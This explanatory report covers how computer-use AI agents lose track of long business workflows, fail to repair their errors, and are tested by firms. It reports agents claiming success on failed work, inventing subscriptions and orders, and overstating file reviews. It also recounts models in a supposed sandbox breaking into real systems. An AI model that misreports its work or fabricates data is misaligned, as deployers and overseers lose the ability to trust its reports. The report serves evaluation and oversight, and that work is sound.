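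Agents can also lose track of a problem they have already found if they leave it out of later notes. On *SaaS-Bench*, agents write a short memory note as they work and can keep a to-do file. In the expense claim with the wrongly dated bill, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the error at step 124 and noted that it had to change the date to 20 March. Shi and colleagues show that by step 165 the agent described the bill in its note only as "created and paid", and it ticked the bill off in its to-do file. The date was still 19 March, but the agent gave it as 20 March in its closing message.

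### How agents lose track on OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab examined agents' runs on *OSWorld 2.0* and concluded that the agents fail mostly by losing track of the task, rather than by mishandling buttons or code. GPT-5.5 labelled the runs of four models, including its own, and people checked the labels. A run can have more than one label.

| Problem in the run | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
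|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted from the goal or lost a constraint | 48% | 54% | 42% | 81% |
| Stopped or declared success too early | 83% | 80% | 78% | 75% |
| Ran short of steps or time | 1% | 24% | 12% | 31% |

Related pieces of information can be far apart, as in the travel expense claim. In a run of 493 steps, the agent read the account codes in the PDF guide at step 9, found the employee number in an old claim at step 139, and started the new claim at step 290. It submitted the claim and earned 76% of the points, losing the rest because the location for the daily allowance was wrong and some images were missing from the attachments. XLANG Lab attributes such errors to agents keeping early findings only in their condensed reasoning.

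Agents also miss information that arrives while they work. In one workflow, an accountant's agent fills in purchase orders under rules a manager posted in a team chat. During the run, the manager makes an exception for a camera, then raises the hardware budget from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved vendor. The agent has to notice each message and correct the entries it already made. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook in order, but both it and MiniMax M3 missed a late approval for a Salesforce purchase.

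Sometimes the information isn't available at all, and the agent should ask for it. One visa application required proof of $18,000, but the applicant's bank certificate showed only $12,000. Weaker agents submitted it anyway, while Claude Opus 4.7 stopped and asked for a new certificate.

XLANG Lab says agents score lowest on workflows that depend on hidden or changing information, but the strict scores don't support this.

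| Workflows that involve | Number | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything (the whole test) | 108 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| New information during the run | 10 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Information the instruction doesn't give | 43 | 18.6% | 14.0% |
| A need to ask the user | 6 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Many items to keep consistent | 43 | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Following a tutorial | 22 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

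Each model completed three of the ten workflows with changing information, about twice its overall rate, although its partial scores on them were slightly below average. XLANG Lab also judged whether a particular difficulty caused the failure in each run, and cautions that raw scores can reflect unrelated problems. The case studies are good evidence that agents lose track in these ways, but they don't establish that changing information makes a workflow especially risky.

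The results for the longest workflows are more consistent, since none of the four models completed any of them. But there are only 17 of these workflows, so any one model's true completion rate could still be as high as about 20%.

### Why late checkpoints fail more often

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi et al.) divided each workflow's checklist into thirds and found that every model's pass rate fell from the early checkpoints to the late ones.

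| Model | First third | Last third | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 39.5% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.9% | 31.8% | 26% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 37.7% | 25.8% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 14.3% | 60% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 35.5% | 22.7% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34.6% | 24.6% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.2% | 26.8% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.7% | 20.1% | 30% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 23.1% | 13.2% | 43% |

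Shi and colleagues argue that the limit is structural because the relative fall is similar across models, but the falls range from 16% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the largest fall, and Shi and colleagues report that it tends to abandon tasks early. An agent that stops halfway fails the late checkpoints even if it has kept track of everything up to that point.

The late checkpoints may also be harder, depend on earlier ones, or come after the agent has used up its steps. These causes mixed in the Arcturus Digital run, where Claude Opus 4.6 failed all six checkpoints in the last third. One, the customer's balance, failed because the agent had entered the company as a person much earlier. Four failed because it never created the celebration event. The agent had not forgotten the event, since its note at step 311 listed the ticketing system as the next job, and it worked for another 87 steps.

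Step limits explain only part of the decline. On *SaaS-Bench*, where all models had the same limit, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 140 steps per task, less than half as many as Gemini 3.5 Flash. It probably rarely reached the limit, yet its pass rate fell too. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 ran short of steps or time in only one of 108 runs but completed none of the longest workflows. Claude Opus 4.7 ran short in 26 runs, so a higher limit might have helped it more.

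An experiment could separate the remaining explanations. A tester would prepare the applications as if someone had done the first two-thirds of the workflow correctly, then give a fresh agent only the last third. This removes the effect of earlier mistakes and leaves the agent plenty of steps to finish. If the agent still fails as often, the late checkpoints are harder. If it does well, the tester can repeat the run with the long record of earlier steps in its context, and a drop in the pass rate would suggest a memory problem. Zhao's arithmetic experiments suggest that a longer prompt can hurt performance by itself, at least in small models. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes a related test called Memory-World, which controls exactly what transient information an agent must store and use later, though only in a simulated environment.

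### Whether better memory raises completion

The simplest remedy is to keep more of the history in a longer context, but a model may not use all of it. *Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence for Efficient Long-Horizon Agent Compression* (2026) cites work on agents whose actions did not reflect information still in their record.

*Pack Light, CarryOn* (Lu, McAuley and Zhang, 2026) compared several kinds of memory on 40 *OSWorld 2.0* workflows, using Claude Opus 4.7 throughout. The paper's own method, CarryOn, keeps the most recent steps in full and a list of goals, constraints and unfinished work. It also keeps pointers to finished work, such as a saved document, with the conditions under which the agent can rely on it.

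| Treatment of earlier steps | Workflows completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 9 of 40 | 50.3% |
| Sliding window | 6 of 40 | 37.4% |
| Ordinary summary | 6 of 40 | 44.9% |
| Summary following CarryOn's principles | 8 of 40 | 50.9% |
| CarryOn | 9 of 40 | 55.9% |

The sliding window and the ordinary summary both did worse than no compression. A difference of three workflows could be due to chance, but the partial scores fell as well. CarryOn avoided this loss but completed no more workflows than the uncompressed agent. When Lu and colleagues removed CarryOn's list of goals and constraints, it completed only seven workflows, which suggests that the original instructions are among the most useful things to preserve.

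On the full test, CarryOn raised strict completion from 15.7% to 19.4%, or from 17 workflows to 21. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because XLANG Lab had already recorded 18.2% for the same model without CarryOn when the model could issue several actions per step. Its partial score in that setup was 48.9%, almost equal to the 49.7% with CarryOn. The savings are much clearer, as CarryOn halved the number of tokens and cut the average cost of a workflow from $36.83 to $23.62.

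The openJiuwen team found a larger benefit on shorter work. On 93 multi-application tasks from OSWorld-Verified, its harness scored 83.2 with the three latest screenshots, 78.1 with every screenshot and 77.1 with only the latest one. The three-screenshot window probably did better here because the harness drops old images but keeps nearly all the text, including whatever the agent wrote down. These tasks take people minutes, so the result may not apply to workflows that last hours.

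Other approaches have less bearing on office work so far. *REMORY* (2026) trains a small network to supplement each summary with information that the text leaves out, and reports consistent gains for two open models on long agent tasks. A separate long-term memory doesn't guarantee success. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026) tests agents on phone tasks that depend heavily on memory. Of the two agents with long-term memory, Agent-S2 completed 27.3% of the tasks and Mobile-Agent-E completed 5.5%, slightly less than GUI-Owl-7B, which had no long-term memory. The agents differ in other ways too, so these scores don't isolate the effect of memory.

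Even an agent that remembers everything it has read can't know what has changed in the applications since. CarryOn checks some files and pages before relying on them, but Lu and colleagues caution that these checks don't verify that the work is correct. If a colleague changes Halden's terms to 60 days at step 40, an agent relying on its memory of step 10 will still enter 45. Reopening Halden's record just before saving the bill would take a few more steps, but it would catch both a forgotten figure and a changed one.

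## Noticing and repairing mistakes

Claude Opus 4.6 failed the *SaaS-Bench* expense claim because of a mistake it had already found. It noticed the wrong date on the bill and clicked "Edit Bill", but Shi and colleagues show that it never checked whether the change had worked. After recording the payment, it treated the bill as complete because the accounting program showed no balance due. Its final message, 86 steps after it found the error, reported that it had entered the intended date.

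To recover from a mistake, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, find where the error began, and repair both the error and everything that followed from it. In the expense claim, the first two steps were easy because the wrong date was on the screen next to a button for changing it, and the agent failed only at the repair. Most of the mistakes that ruin long workflows are harder to recover from, because the agent has usually moved on to another screen by the time anything looks wrong.

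### How mistakes stay hidden

Hu and colleagues built OS-RecoveryEval to test the three stages separately. Six agents attempted the 184 personal-assistant tasks of MyPCBench three times each. When an agent failed a task all three times, the team kept its best failed run, which gave 619 failures. Ten graduate students then searched each run for its root-cause error, the earliest mistake that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task.

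The team removed any unrelated earlier mistakes and replayed each run to a point 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root-cause error. It then returned control, along with the run's history, to the agent that had made the error. Short runs didn't reach all six points, so there were 2,250 restarts in total.

| Kind of root-cause error | Share of failures | Most common forms |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 36.1% | actions that achieve nothing (12.6%), misjudging progress (9.7%) |
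| Termination | 23.5% | using up the step limit (12.7%), stopping too early (10.8%) |
| Planning | 21.2% | inventing data (9.1%), using the wrong records or dates (8.1%) |
| Execution | 19.1% | choosing the wrong control (7.3%), missing the right one (6.0%) |

Execution errors, the misclicks and typing mistakes people tend to expect from these agents, usually show on the next screen. The other kinds of error often leave a screen that looks normal. The median error took 17 steps to surface, and 60% of the errors surfaced only at the final step.

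One run by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model, shows how a mistake can spread to a saved file and a public post without producing an error message. The agent had to find a user's recurring charges at the bank, write a memo listing the most expensive ones to cancel, and post about them on a professional network. At step 4 it saw a page with seven automatic payments but opened none of them. At step 14 it left the bank's site after looking only at the user's investments. It then wrote a memo with four invented subscriptions and their prices, saved it at step 54, and published the list at step 64.

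Agents seldom noticed such errors without help. Hu and colleagues counted an agent as aware if its reasoning after the restart mentioned a problem in the earlier work. GPT-5.5 was aware in 38% of its restarts and Qwen3.5 in 20%, with the other four agents in between. In restarts immediately after the error, the agents that did notice took between 9 and 42 steps on average to do so, depending on the model.

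These figures cover only the errors each agent handles worst, so they don't show how often agents catch their mistakes in general. They exclude any slip that an agent corrects during an ordinary run, because it can't be a root-cause error, and any task that the agent completes at least once in three attempts. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which completed 85% of the tasks from a clean start and contributed only 27 failures. Its awareness rate is based on unusually hard problems, so a comparison with weaker agents, which failed many easier tasks, understates its advantage.

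### Finding where the error began

Hu and colleagues ran every restart three times, with a different amount of help each time. In the first, they told the agent only to continue. In the second, the agent received a notice that an earlier step contained an error. In the third, the notice also included the step number, the application and the type of error. A restart counted as a recovery only if the agent then completed the whole task.

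| Agent | Restarts | Recovered without help | Told there was an error | Told where it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69 | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 4.6% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 571 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

For the three strongest agents combined, a general warning raised recovery by about 6 percentage points, while the detailed notice raised it by about 19. Much of the difficulty is therefore in tracing a problem to its source. Some of the gain may come from knowing the type of error, which the detailed notice also gave.

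How much help agents needed depended on the type of error. In restarts immediately after the error, agents recovered 48 times without a hint, 33 of them from execution errors. The general warning added 15 recoveries, nearly all from perception errors, because agents reread what they had misread. The detailed notice added another 23, including 19 from planning errors. No agent recovered from a planning error without a hint. If an agent has decided to use last year's records, for example, every later screen will be consistent with that decision, and the agent will discover the mistake only by returning to the instruction.

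Termination errors accounted for almost a quarter of the failures but only two of the 86 recoveries with the detailed notice. Some agents with these errors treated the task as finished, and others were stuck in a loop. In a similar stall, classed as a perception error, EvoCUA-32B acted as if a command was still running and waited 96 times in a row, although the terminal showed an empty prompt and had never received the command.

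Errors that crossed applications were particularly hard to trace. In these restarts, the unaided agents returned to the application where the error began only 33% of the time. In the rest, they worked on the later results, which in the subscription task would mean editing the post without returning to the bank, and none of those attempts succeeded. The general warning raised the rate of returning to the original application from 33% to 39%, and the detailed notice raised it to 93%.

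Recovery also depends on how many steps have passed since the error. The agents kept only their 20 latest screenshots, so they eventually lost the one of the screen where the error occurred. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered unaided in 29% of restarts immediately after the error and in 18% of restarts 20 steps later. At 25 steps, when that screenshot was no longer available, none of the six agents recovered in any of 180 restarts.

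Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to zero largely to the lost screenshot. This is plausible, but there is little evidence on the strongest agents. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3 account for only 19 of the 180 restarts, so their true recovery rate at that distance could be as high as about 18%. The extra five steps also give an error more time to spread. The result therefore supports the conclusion that old errors are very hard to repair more strongly than the conclusion that a longer window would solve the problem.

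### Repairing what followed

In cross-application restarts, agents that went back to the right application recovered only about one time in ten, with or without a hint. The detailed notice helped because many more agents went back after seeing it, but they were no better at repairing the damage once there.

The figure of one in ten is too pessimistic for the best agents, because 83% of the restarts come from the three weaker ones. But even when given the step, the application and the type of error, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 failed in nearly 60% of their restarts, and Kimi-K3 failed in almost 70%. In the subscription task, a full repair would mean reading the seven automatic payments, rewriting the saved memo, and dealing with a post that people may already have read.

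Hu and colleagues conclude that repair is a serious barrier in its own right, but their test can't fully separate it from the difficulty of the task. Each agent was tested only on tasks it had already failed three times, and an attempt also counts as a failure if the agent corrects the original error and then makes a new one. None of the agents uses the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may well do better.

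Results are more encouraging for fresher and simpler mistakes. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took successful runs on two desktop tests, OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, had the agent's own model deliberately go off course for about one step or for five, and tested whether the agent could restore the earlier state. The state counted as restored if the screen closely matched the original and replaying the rest of the successful run completed the task. The replay catches changes that the screen doesn't show, such as an altered settings file.

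Agents that simply continued from the error almost never restored the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1% of the time on average. When agents were instructed to go back and shown a picture of the state to restore, success rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points. The gain was largest for general-purpose models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and much smaller for open models with extra training in computer use. Bang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models can recover, but that ordinary instructions don't prompt them to.

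The low rate without instructions is partly due to how the test defines success. An agent that fixes a mistake by moving forward, such as typing the right date over the wrong one and saving, never returns to the earlier screen, so the test counts it as a failure. For office work, this is often better than restoring an old state. The improvement with instructions is more informative and agrees with results from OS-RecoveryEval, where agents also did much better once someone told them what to go back to.

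Better recovery hardly changed how many ordinary tasks the agents completed. Bang and colleagues added recovery attempts to full OSWorld runs, using the same model for both the task and the recovery.

| Agent on OSWorld | Without recovery attempts | With recovery attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

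These are averages over only two runs, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The two agents that got worse were also poor at restoring earlier states, so a failed repair may have done further damage. In one case, an agent tried to return to an open font menu but left a terminal window covering it, then scrolled as though the menu were still in view. Telling an agent to undo its mistakes is therefore risky unless something confirms that the undo worked.

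### Training agents to recover

Developers mostly train computer-use agents on examples of successful work, so the agents see few examples of someone finding an error and tracing it to its source. Hu and colleagues created such examples with a method called ReRail.

ReRail first joins short OSWorld tasks into longer workflows. The agent must now get a number from the first task's result that the second task's instruction used to supply, so a mistake in one application can carry over into the next. A program completes each workflow correctly and records every intermediate value. When an agent fails a workflow, comparing its run with this record locates the first error without a human annotator.

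The system then restarts the agent at various points after the error and has a model attempt a repair. If the model fails, it gets more detailed hints, and a stronger model tries last. ReRail keeps the first repair that passes the final check and deletes the hints. The training data includes only the faulty history and the successful repair, so the model has to learn to find the error from the history alone. The finished dataset contains 8,577 repairs.

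After training on this set, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B noticed errors in 32% of its restarts, up from 20%, and its unaided recovery rate rose from 0.4% to 10.3%. It also completed 24.5% of MyPCBench tasks from a clean start, compared with 9.2% before. A version trained on a similar amount of error-free work completed 13.8% from a clean start but recovered no more often than the original model. The gain in recovery therefore came from the examples of repair, not just from more training.

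The trained model also corrected an error made by the stronger Kimi-K3. The user had asked for his usual order from a salad restaurant. Kimi-K3 put together a plausible meal from the menu and described it as his usual one, without opening his past orders. When the trained model took over from that point, it checked four earlier receipts, found a Kale Caesar in half of them, and completed the task. Of Kimi-K3's 175 restarts, the trained model recovered in 26 and Kimi-K3 itself in 21.

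The training helped less as more steps passed after an error. The trained model recovered from 16% of its own errors immediately, 5% after 15 steps, and none after 20 or 25. Hu and colleagues suggest combining the training with a separate memory and a way to restore the computer to an earlier state.

Training can also make agents too quick to redo correct work. Every restart in OS-RecoveryEval contains an error, so an agent that redoes earlier work indiscriminately gets credit for it. One variant of the model, trained on workflows without the correctness checks, recovered more often than the main version (13.0%) but completed only 17.2% of tasks from a clean start. In an office, most of the records an agent has already entered will be right, so repeatedly reopening them wastes time and may introduce new errors.

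### What an agent's "done" is worth

An agent that hasn't noticed its mistake will naturally report success. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 361 OSWorld tasks, using an agent built on Qwen3.7-Plus. The agent failed 71 tasks. In 64 of these it ended by claiming success, and in 61 of those it mentioned no obstacle. The other seven failed runs hit the step limit or a content filter. The agent could have declared failure at any time, but it never did in about 9,100 model calls.

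When this agent reported that it was done, it was right 80.7% of the time. Its overall success rate was 80.3%, so the report added almost no information about whether it had succeeded.

The agent claimed success in 92% of its successful runs and 90% of its failed ones. If a share *q* of all runs succeed, and the agent claims success in a share *a* of the successful runs and a share *b* of the failed ones, the chance that a claim is true is *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*). This is close to *q* when *a* and *b* are nearly equal, as they are here. If an agent with the same claim rates completed only 20.6% of its workflows, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on *OSWorld 2.0*, about 21% of its claims of success would be true.

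For a deployer, "done" therefore mainly means that the agent has stopped, and is only weak evidence that the work is right. That evidence is weakest on long workflows, where failures are most common. A weaker agent in the same study, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, gave somewhat more informative reports. It succeeded on 32.1% of all tasks and 44.9% of those it reported as done, but a firm still couldn't rely on reports that were wrong more than half the time.

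Misleading software makes the problem worse. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) had agents do 519 tasks on imitation consumer websites. The agents did each task once normally and once with an added difficulty that a competent user could detect and get around. Some sites hid a button or returned a temporary error, and others appeared to save a change but stored nothing.

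The added difficulties lowered the completion rates of six agents by an average of 22.9 percentage points. For people who tried a sample of 140 tasks, the drop was 10.0 points on the first attempt and 5.7 on the second. In 75% of the agents' classified failures, the agent declared the run finished when a required change was missing. Depending on the model, 54% to 85% of the runs that the agents declared finished had failed.

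The false confirmations did the most damage, with agents failing 70% of the runs that included one. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item, received a success message, and stopped at step 5 without opening the order to check whether its status had changed. Real business software seldom reports a save that never happened, so a firm should expect lower failure rates than these. But business software often does something similar, such as keeping a bill as a draft after the user clicks "Post", and an agent that doesn't check the result would miss that too.

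These six agents read web pages as text. Yin and colleagues also tested three that used only screenshots. Those agents got stuck repeating an action more often and declared only 38% to 51% of their runs finished. Between 65% and 94% of those declarations were wrong.

Newer models still overstate their work, at least when reviewing files. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of documents or code and describe how they had done it. All the files fitted within the models' context, but in 67.9% of runs the agent didn't look at every file. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent claimed a full review or didn't mention that it had skipped files.

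Claude Opus 5 admitted that it had not looked at everything in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews, Claude Fable 5 in 13 of 53, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 of 59. The measure was generous to the agents, since it counted a file as looked at if the agent had seen a single distinctive line. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had looked at everything. None of this work involved operating software through a screen, but a firm that asks an agent to check a folder of invoices would face the same risk.

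Having another AI model read the agent's account is a poor way to catch its mistakes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined nearly 10,000 runs of customer-service agents that work through software commands. The AI models judging these runs tended to accept confident closing statements, such as a message that a refund had gone through, as evidence that the agent had done the work. Even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

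False claims by agents accounted for 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. In 79% of the telecom failures, the agent ended by admitting that it couldn't finish or by handing the case to a person. Advani suggests that independent checking may discourage false reports, but cautions that more settings of this kind are needed to establish the cause. The telecom tasks also differed from the others in other ways.

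## Testing an agent on your own workflows

Public scores come from tests on other firms' software and tasks, and an agent's own report is weak evidence that its work is right. A firm can get better evidence by running the agent on the firm's own cases in a copy of its applications, then checking the records.

### Choosing cases and writing down the right result

The test should cover the types of workflow the firm might hand over, such as "enter a supplier's bill and close the ticket". Before any run, someone who does this work writes down the correct final state for each case. For the Halden bill, that means the six checkpoints and a list of the only things that may change: one new bill with its ledger entries, and one ticket.

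Each item on the checklist should test exactly what the instruction states and accept every result that satisfies it, as Dong and colleagues recommend. If the ticket's note must give the bill's number, the instruction should include that requirement or refer to a written procedure that does.

The test cases should be a random sample of real work, for example 100 of last quarter's bill tickets. If staff pick cases from memory, they will probably pick tidy ones.

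Random draws contain few awkward cases, so the firm should add some on purpose. Useful ones include two suppliers with similar names, an invoice that someone has already entered, and an invoice nobody should pay, where the agent should stop and ask. Another is a fact that changes during the run. In an example from *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), a code on the screen changed from 5858 to 2860 while the agent was reasoning, and the agent entered 5858. A tester can imitate this by changing Halden's payment terms after the agent has read them.

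Awkward cases added to the test need a separate score. Suppose an agent completes 95 of 100 randomly drawn ordinary cases and 10 of 20 awkward ones. Pooling the results gives a completion rate of 87.5%, but if awkward cases make up a tenth of the real work, the expected rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50%, or 90.5%.

### Building a copy that can be reset

A firm that runs the software itself can follow the setup in *SaaS-Bench*. Shi and colleagues put each application in a container, a sealed package that starts the same way every time. They fixed the software versions, configuration files, starting data and startup scripts. If a vendor hosts the software, the firm will usually need a test account from the vendor and should find out whether it can restore that account to a saved state.

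Writing an imitation of the software is the fallback. In *UI-CUBE*, Cristescu and colleagues needed 2,000 to 4,000 lines of code for each business application they imitated, plus 100 to 300 lines for each task. An imitation also leaves out the odd behaviour of the real forms, which often causes agents to fail.

A clerk has already done the work in past cases, so the copy should hold the data as it stood before the clerk started. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a study from Meta, recommend checking automatically that each case is possible, that its data are consistent, and that the task isn't already complete at the start. Dates need checking too, since an accounting system may refuse a bill for a closed period. A person should then carry out each case in the copy to confirm that it works.

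The firm also has to verify that the copy is isolated. In September 2026 Anthropic described cybersecurity tests in which it had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and the models broke into real systems. Neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner knew about the connection until a review of 141,006 runs revealed it.

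Before the first run, someone should try to open the live accounting system, reach an outside website and send an e-mail to an outside address from the test machine. All three attempts should fail, and the agent's passwords should not work on any live system. These checks need repeating whenever the set-up changes.

### Checking the records

After each run, a program should query the databases and files to verify each checkpoint. The tester should then restore the starting state so that changes from one run don't affect the next.

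Judging success by the agent's closing message instead can overstate the completion rate by a lot or hardly at all, depending on the harness. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 152 tasks on imitation shopping, travel and document sites that log user actions. In the OpenManus harness, GPT-5.6 Luna reported finishing every task, but the logs confirmed only 59%. In OpenHands, the same model reported finishing 63.8%, and the logs confirmed 62.5%.

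An agent can also finish a task without reporting it. Fara-1.5-9B, a small agent that works from screenshots, completed 63.8% of the tasks but didn't report that it was done in almost a quarter of those successful runs. In an accounts department, a colleague might then enter the same bill again.

The tester needs to check for extra changes as well as missing ones. On Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues also fail a run for extra changes, such as a refund that alters another customer's record. A firm can do this by comparing the whole database before and after the run and flagging every difference that isn't on a list of permitted changes. The first few comparisons will also flag harmless differences, such as login times, which the tester can add to the list.

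The checking program also needs to be tested, since public benchmarks have marked correct work as failed. It should pass work that a person has done correctly, even by an unusual route. It should fail copies of that work that each contain one deliberate fault, such as a wrong date, an unposted draft or a duplicate bill.

Some results, such as the wording of a letter, need a human or AI judge. Having the same AI judge rate a result repeatedly adds little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings on the study's main test, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes.

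### How many cases are enough

A completion rate from a small test is only an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval shows how far off it could reasonably be. D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which works even for small samples and for rates close to 0% or 100%. If *p* is the observed rate over *n* independent cases and *z* is 1.96, the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

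For the four successes in 106 on *SaaS-Bench*, this gives about 1.5% to 9.3%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 0.1% to 7.4%. For a test with no failures, the simpler formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the agent were certain never to fail.

An observed rate of 90% can mean quite different things:

| Cases completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 74% to 97% |
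| 54 of 60 | 80% to 95% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 270 of 300 | 86% to 93% |

A firm may mainly want to rule out a high failure rate. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *f* is 5%, that chance first drops below 5% at 59 runs, so a firm needs 59 runs without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 5%. To claim a rate under 1%, it needs 299. Tests that allow a few failures need more runs.

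| Failures allowed | Runs needed to claim under 5% | Runs needed to claim under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The test that allows no failures needs the fewest runs, but it often rejects good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure, but an 87% chance of passing the test that allows two failures in 124 runs. The firm must choose the test before starting, because the 95% confidence level doesn't hold if it keeps adding runs until the result looks acceptable.

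### Why repeated runs aren't new cases

Running one bill 59 times doesn't satisfy the rule. If the agent handles that bill correctly once, it will probably do so again, and the firm learns nothing about how the agent handles the supplier with two similar names.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, uses a standard correction for this. If a test runs each of *n* cases *m* times, the runs give about as much information as *nm*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent runs, where *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between cases rather than between runs of the same case. *ρ* is 1 when every case always passes or always fails, so repeats add nothing, and 0 when all cases are equally hard, so every run counts as independent.

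The Thinkingbox results show how large the correction can be. Claude Opus 5 ran each of 507 workflows 20 times and completed 66.50% of the 10,140 runs, with a standard error of 1.91 points. About 610 independent runs would give the same standard error, which implies a *ρ* of roughly 0.82. Kimi-K3 was less consistent from run to run, so its *ρ* was about 0.47 and its 10,140 runs gave about as much precision as 1,020 independent runs.

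With a *ρ* of 0.82, 100 runs are equivalent to 23 independent ones if a firm runs 20 cases five times each, and to 100 if it runs 100 different cases once each.

Confidence intervals are far too narrow if they account only for differences between runs. D'Oro and colleagues simulated tests based on their results from 15 imitation phone apps, where agents nearly always passed or nearly always failed a given version of a task. Such intervals should have contained the true rate 95% of the time but did so only 17% of the time. Also accounting for different data and screens raised this to 56%, and adding different tasks raised it to 95%.

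Repeated runs are still useful because they show which cases the agent gets right every time (pass^k). Running each of 100 cases three times would be a reasonable plan. To calculate the interval, the tester averages the runs of each case. A program then draws 100 cases at random from the 100, allowing the same case to be drawn more than once, and averages their results. It does this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of those averages is the interval. If there are no failures, this method gives an interval of zero width, so the tester should use the earlier table instead, counting each case once.

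### What to record

Each type of workflow needs its own results, because an average over bills, leave requests and customer records can hide one that the agent rarely completes. An invented example with one run per case might look like this:

| | Supplier bills | Customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 60 |
| Strict completion | 88 (80% to 93%) | 57 (86% to 98%) |
| Visible failures | 5 | 2 |
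| Silent failures | 7 (3% to 14%) | 1 (0.3% to 9%) |
| Median time | 14 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Cost per attempt | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| Cost per verified success | $3.41 | $2.11 |

In a visible failure, the agent stops, reports a problem or runs out of steps, so someone knows to take over. Silent failures need a separate row because nobody will look for them. If the agent reported all of its successes, 7 of the 95 bills it marked as done were wrong. There was one silent failure among the customer records, but the true rate of silent failures for that task could be almost 9%.

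Dong and colleagues suggest reporting the cost per verified success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including checking, divided by the number of correct results. In *WebPageBench*, GLM-5.2 run through OpenHands completed 76 tasks for $76.08, or about $1.00 each, while GPT-5.6 Luna with the Browser Use harness completed 107 for $3.23, or about 3 cents each. These sums cover only the runs, so a firm would have to add the cost of checking.

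For each failure, the tester should also record the step and application where the root-cause error occurred. If the agent left Halden's cost centre blank at step 38 and closed the ticket at step 60, the tester should record step 38. Before blaming the agent, the tester should rule out a broken case or checking program, as Dong and colleagues did in their audit.

This requires a full log of screenshots, actions, software responses and times. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from 150 recorded runs, one AI reviewer changed its verdict on 12 runs and another on 13. Without screenshots, the reviewers also caught fewer of the runs that a benchmark had wrongly marked as failures. One caught 8 instead of 14, and the other caught 6 instead of 10.

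### From the copy to live work

Good results in the copy justify a trial on live work. The firm should introduce the agent in three stages and write down in advance the conditions for stopping each one.

In the first stage, the agent reads the invoice and the supplier's record and drafts the bill, and a clerk checks the draft and enters it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar arrangement for applications, in which an agent summarises files or makes recommendations and passes borderline cases to people for full review. The firm should count how often the clerk has to correct a draft. Since the agent never posts anything, this stage can't show whether it notices when a bill has been saved as a draft instead of posted.

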